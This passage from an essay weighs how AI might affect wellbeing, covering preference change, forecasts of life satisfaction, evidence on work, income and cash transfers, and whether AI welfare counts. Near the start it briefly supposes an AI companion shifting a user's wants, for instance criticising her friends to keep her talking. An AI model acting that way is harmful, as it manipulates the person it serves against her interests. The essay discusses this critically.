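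Another proposal is to compare Ana's new wants with those she would have developed without the AI. Nobody can observe what she would have wanted, and for children who grow up with AI, the comparison may not be meaningful. A stricter rule would allow a change only if her earlier and later selves both prefer the result. This would rule out the companion, but it would also rule out a system that helps a gambler quit if the gambler objects at the start.

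Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals, including several of these, for an AI whose users' preferences can change. Each goal either let the AI influence people in ways they would probably not want or made it too cautious.

Some philosophers would ask what Ana would choose if she fully understood both lives. Paul's argument makes this test hard to apply, because living either life may change the values by which Ana judges the other. The choir could rank higher on an objective list of what makes a life good because of its friendships, but somebody has to write that list and defend it to people who disagree.

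It may be more practical to judge how a change came about. If Ana asked the companion to help her enjoy being alone, she has less reason to complain than if it criticised her friends to keep her talking. But if the change happened over hundreds of conversations, she might never have a clear moment to refuse it, and the companion could also influence which methods she considers acceptable.

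## Forecasts of life satisfaction

An economist can avoid choosing between Ana's earlier and later preferences by asking her how well her life is going. Pollsters usually ask this with the Cantril ladder, on which 0 is the worst possible life for the person answering and 10 is the best. Gallup asks about 1,000 people per country each year, and the World Happiness Report publishes three-year averages. The American average for 2022–24 was 6.72.

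Karger and colleagues asked their respondents to forecast this number. The median economist expected 6.7 in 2050, and 6.5 if AI progress is rapid. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2050, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| | Unconditional | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 6.7 (6.2–7.0) | 6.7 (6.3–7.0) | 6.5 (5.7–7.1) |
| AI experts | 6.7 (6.2–7.0) | 6.7 (6.5–7.0) | 6.5 (5.2–7.2) |
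| Superforecasters | 7.0 (6.7–7.0) | 7.0 (6.5–7.0) | 7.0 (6.3–7.2) |
| Public | 6.7 (6.2–7.0) | 6.6 (6.2–7.0) | 6.9 (6.0–7.5) |

Individual answers about rapid progress varied widely, even though the medians are close together. A quarter of the economists expected 5.7 or less, a loss of at least a full point, and a quarter of the AI experts expected 5.2 or less. A quarter of the public expected 7.5 or more. Many respondents evidently thought AI would change people's lives a good deal but disagreed about whether the change would be good or bad. The 95 percent confidence interval for the economists' median under rapid progress runs from 6.0 to 7.0, so the survey is weak evidence that economists as a group expect AI to lower life satisfaction.

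### Knowledge or habit

A later panel gave similar answers for the whole world. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advanced. Yet the experts thought rapid progress would raise growth in rich countries to 5 percent a year by 2050. Many respondents noted that the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and recent inflation had hardly changed the world average. Some expected the new wealth to be poorly shared, or feared a "crisis in human purpose".

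Simple rules are also hard to beat when forecasting life satisfaction. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports on two tournaments held during the first year of the pandemic. Teams of social scientists received three to four years of monthly American data and forecast up to a year ahead. They predicted life satisfaction more accurately than members of the public did, but they did not beat all three simple rules (the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend) in either tournament. In the second tournament they did beat the average of the three. Expertise seems to have helped a little over a few months, which provides only modest support for a forecast about 2050.

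National averages also move much more than the world average. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, compares life satisfaction in 2006–10 and 2023–25 across 136 countries. It rose significantly in 79 and fell significantly in 41. It rose by a point or more in 21 countries, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe, and fell by more than a point in eight, mostly in or near war zones. Among people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, it fell by an average of 0.86 points.

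The American series is not especially stable either. The 2013 World Happiness Report put the average for 2010–12 at 7.08. It had fallen by 0.36 points, to 6.72, by 2022–24, and then rose to 6.82 for 2023–25. Because the last two averages share two years, the rise implies that Americans rated their lives nearly 0.3 points higher in 2025 than in 2022, which is more than the 0.2-point difference between the economists' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

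A flat forecast is therefore sensible for someone who doesn't know whether life satisfaction will rise or fall, but it is poor evidence that AI will make little difference. Karger and colleagues asked only for a central estimate on this question, so someone certain of 6.5 would have given the same answer as someone who thought anything from 4 to 9 equally likely.

### What the forecast implies

The economists' forecasts of income and life satisfaction fit together only if something else makes people less satisfied. Suppose life satisfaction rises by 0.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of income, so that doubling someone's income adds about 0.35 points. This is an illustrative figure, and estimates vary. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects household income to rise from $80,610 to $100,000, which would add

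0.5 × ln(100,000 / 80,610) ≈ 0.11 points

| Economists' forecasts for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |
| Gain in life satisfaction from income | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Forecast change in life satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Implied loss from everything else | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.33 |

About 0.09 points of the loss appear even with slow progress, so faster AI would have to account for the other 0.24. These numbers are rough because the forecasts are rounded to a tenth of a point, and the people in the middle on income may not be in the middle on satisfaction.

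Lost jobs explain little of the 0.24. The economists' forecasts of labour force participation and unemployment imply that 56.2 percent of adults would have jobs in 2050 under slow progress and 51.7 percent under rapid progress. A typical estimate is that unemployment lowers a person's life satisfaction by 0.7 points beyond the effect of lower income. If each extra person without a job lost that much, the national average would fall by 0.03. To produce the whole 0.24, each of them would have to lose more than 5 points on a ten-point ladder.

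Most of the loss would have to come from people whose employment had not changed. Fear of losing a job could account for it. If half of all adults were worried enough to rate their lives 0.4 points lower, the average would fall by 0.2. Resentment of the very rich, weaker friendships or more bitter politics could also contribute. Another possible explanation is that the economists never compared their two answers.

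Losses of this size have happened before. Real median household income in the United States rose by about a fifth between 2010–12 and 2022–24, which should have raised life satisfaction by nearly 0.1 points. Life satisfaction fell by 0.36 points instead, so other causes lowered it by about 0.45 points in 12 years. Researchers still disagree about what those causes were.

### Income and reported wellbeing

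The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans on average had become no happier since the 1940s, although their incomes had risen much. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people have what Keynes called relative needs, which a general rise in income does not satisfy.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the Easterlin paradox in 2008. With data from more countries, they found that life satisfaction tended to rise as countries grew richer, by about as much as comparisons between rich and poor countries would predict. Easterlin replied that they had mixed short-term swings with long-term trends. A recession lowers both income and satisfaction, so the two can move together for a few years even if they don't over several decades. Stevenson and Wolfers accepted that the United States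 was an exception to their finding, so their case is weakest for the country in Karger and colleagues' survey. If income had no lasting effect, the implied loss under rapid progress would be 0.22 points instead of 0.33, and if the effect were twice the illustrative figure, the loss would be 0.44.

Even explosive growth might raise reported satisfaction only modestly. By the illustrative figure, a tenfold rise in income would raise the American average by 1.15 points, to about 7.9. Finland, which is poorer than the United States, already averages 7.76. Costa Rica averages 7.44 with roughly a third of American income per head. A forecaster would learn more about life satisfaction in 2050 by finding out what these countries do well than by working out whether growth will be 2.5 or 5 percent, although nobody knows how much of what they do the United States could copy.

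People also adapt to new circumstances. A famous 1978 study found that 22 lottery winners were hardly happier than their neighbours. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini later surveyed Swedish lottery players, including far more winners, 5 to 22 years after they had played. They found that people who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. However, a lottery winner becomes richer than the people around her, which would not happen to most people if everyone's income rose together.

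The ladder itself may also change, because people rate their lives against the best life they can imagine, and that standard may rise as conditions improve. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik tested this in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* using old American polls that asked people to rate their lives both now and some years earlier. If the average rating is 6 in both 1960 and 1965, for example, but people in 1965 remember their lives in 1960 as a 5, either they remember wrongly or they now use a stricter scale. Prati and Senik assume a stricter scale and conclude that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. Their result depends on accurate memories, but people may remember the past as worse than it was because they like to believe that their lives have improved.

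If the scale shifts, a forecast of 6.5 could be right even if life improves enormously. A healthy woman of seventy might rate her life an 8 today. If AI made it possible to stay young until 120, but only for people richer than she is, she might rate the same life a 5.

### Losing a job and receiving cash

Unemployment lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men through the 1980s and found that most of the harm remained after accounting for income. An experiment in Bangladesh by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separates the effects of work and income more cleanly. They divided 745 Rohingya refugees into a group that received paid work, a group that received the same amount of money without work, and a control group. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than money alone did, and 66 percent of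 the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the largest recent American trial of unconditional cash, in Texas and Illinois. Starting in late 2020, it gave about 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 similar people $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes, with household earnings averaging about $30,000. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Much of the freed time went to leisure. Sarah Miller and colleagues found that stress and mental distress fell markedly in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

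This looks like adaptation, but other explanations are possible. Recipients knew that the money would stop, and the first year fell in the worst part of the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have relieved more stress than it did later. A large lasting gain was also unlikely from the start, since the illustrative income figure implies that the payments would add about 0.16 points on the ladder. The trial is better evidence about modest support for poor workers than about life without work, because most recipients kept their jobs and lived among people who also had jobs.

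Studies of AI at work have found mixed effects so far. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Osea Giuntella and colleagues, 2025) compared Germans in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It found no significant harm to mental health or life satisfaction, though workers who themselves reported more contact with AI were slightly less satisfied. Its data end in 2020, before chatbots became common. In online experiments with more than 3,500 people, Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) found that using AI on one task improved the work but left people less motivated and more bored when they did the next task alone. In a trial at Procter & Gamble, by contrast, professionals who used AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration than those who did not. All three studies are limited to people who still have work.

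### If nobody needs to work

A person who loses her job while her friends keep theirs may feel ashamed, and this part of the harm could fade if few people had jobs. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also unemployed. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired and were no longer expected to work, though little else in their daily lives had changed.

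Other evidence suggests that shame is only part of the problem. When the textile factory closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal around 1930, most families lost their livelihood together. Researchers found the villagers sinking into apathy. They had far more time to read, yet borrowed about half as many library books as before. Joblessness was also normal among the refugees in Hussam's experiment, and they still gained from having work. But both groups were very poor, and neither had chosen its situation, so these cases may be a poor guide to a rich society that chooses to give up work.

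A forecaster could make some progress by asking which benefits of work depend on other people working. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists several benefits besides pay, including a structure for the day, identity, company, status and bargaining power. Lacking the status of a job should hurt less when hardly anyone has one. Lacking a structure for the day is just as bad when other people lack it too, although they would have more time to keep each other company. The loss of bargaining power could be worse if nobody worked, because nobody could threaten to strike. Ruan recommends judging a transition by what replaces each of these benefits, because employment figures don't measure this.

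Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs, in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), ask how a government that wanted the greatest total welfare would reduce work as machines improved. In simple terms, a person should keep working as long as

wage × value of an extra dollar + enjoyment of the job > value of the free time

As machines make everyone richer, an extra dollar matters less, so people have less reason to work for pay. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, $20 is worth a tenth as much to someone living on $400,000 a year as to someone living on $40,000. Falling wages weaken the reason to work further. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least should stop working first, whereas many current welfare systems press these people to work. Anyone who likes working could continue. Work that helps other people, for instance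 by keeping a community together, might deserve a subsidy, but Korinek and Juelfs expect that other ways of providing these benefits would be better in the long run.

Their plan would phase out work gradually, so for many years some people would have stopped working while most had not. If Clark is right about shame, that is when being without a job hurts most. Shortening everyone's hours together would avoid this, but it would keep people in jobs they dislike and lose more output. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario describes a society at this stage, with about half of adults still employed in 2050. Existing studies of unemployment are much more relevant to that society than to one where nobody works.

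In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what would remain for people to do if machines did everything better. People who lose their jobs still have plenty of useful things to do at home. Bostrom distinguishes this from a deeper redundancy, in which even those things become pointless. People would have less reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to choose a present for a friend if an AI could pick one she would like more. A parent might wonder whether a machine would bring up their child better.

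Bostrom thinks life could still go well because people could have great pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also create purposes by setting themselves goals and rules, as golfers do when they refuse to carry the ball to the hole by hand. Some purposes might remain without anyone having to invent them, because a promise to a friend or a family tradition requires a particular person to keep it. These are reasons to think that a good life without useful work is possible, but they don't establish how many people would live one. The apathy in Marienthal shows that free time alone doesn't produce a good life.

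Bostrom also considers technology that lets people alter their own mental states directly. If someone could choose to feel content, her answer on the ladder would depend mostly on that choice, and past data on income, work and friendship would no longer help to predict it.

### Who is counted

Average life satisfaction doesn't account for how long people live. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. If people rated their lives at 6.5 with rapid progress and 6.7 with slow progress, multiplying years by ratings would give 618 and 570. A lifetime would then contain about 8 percent more satisfaction with rapid progress, despite the lower average. The experts also expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with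 1.65 million with slow progress. Many of those saved would live in poor countries and rate their lives below the world average, so saving them could lower that average.

The ladder leaves out animals, and it would leave out any AI systems whose lives can go well or badly. It is an open question whether such systems will exist, but Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that they are a realistic possibility in the near future. If suffering depends on how a mind works rather than on whether it is made of cells, a machine that worked in the right way could suffer, and it would be hard to justify ignoring it just because it was a machine.

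If AI systems might have feelings, a forecast of total welfare could depend mainly on whether their lives were good or bad. Suppose 100 billion AI systems were running. If each had a 1 percent chance of having feelings, and those feelings would matter a tenth as much as a person's, the systems would count in expectation for as much as 100 million people. If the chance were 10 percent and their feelings would matter as much as ours, they would count for 10 billion, more than the present human population. Hanson's copied minds would be a clearer case, and a poll of the remaining humans would miss nearly everyone in the economy he describes.

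There are also good reasons to leave AI systems out, at least for now. Scientists have no accepted test for consciousness in machines, and some think it requires a living body. Asking the systems does not help much, because a language model trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, and its developer can train it to answer 3 or 9 on the ladder. Counting systems that feel nothing could divert money from people, and it would give companies an incentive to run millions of contented copies and claim credit for the welfare. If a tiny probability of consciousness multiplied by a huge number of systems can outweigh everything else, the forecast will depend mostly on the forecaster's least reliable guess.

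Even if we were sure that an AI system had feelings, it would be hard to know how many subjects to count. A chatbot holding a million conversations might be one subject, a million or something in between. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) studies how this problem affects a standard result in welfare economics: under certain conditions, markets can reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributes wealth. The result assumes a fixed list of people whose welfare counts. If AI systems can copy themselves, merge or split, the list keeps changing, and someone has to decide which systems belong on it and when two systems count as the same one. Perrier takes no position on whether any AI systems belong on the list, but shows that the decision has to stay the same wherever the argument is applied.

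Ruan counts only people and the planet, and would revisit this if credible evidence of AI sentience appeared. That is a reasonable starting point for a forecast of human lives, but that evidence may arrive slowly and remain disputed, while the number of systems grows quickly. A forecaster could instead report people and AI systems separately, giving the number of systems, the chance that they have feelings and the weight given to each. Readers who reject any of those guesses could still use the forecast for people.
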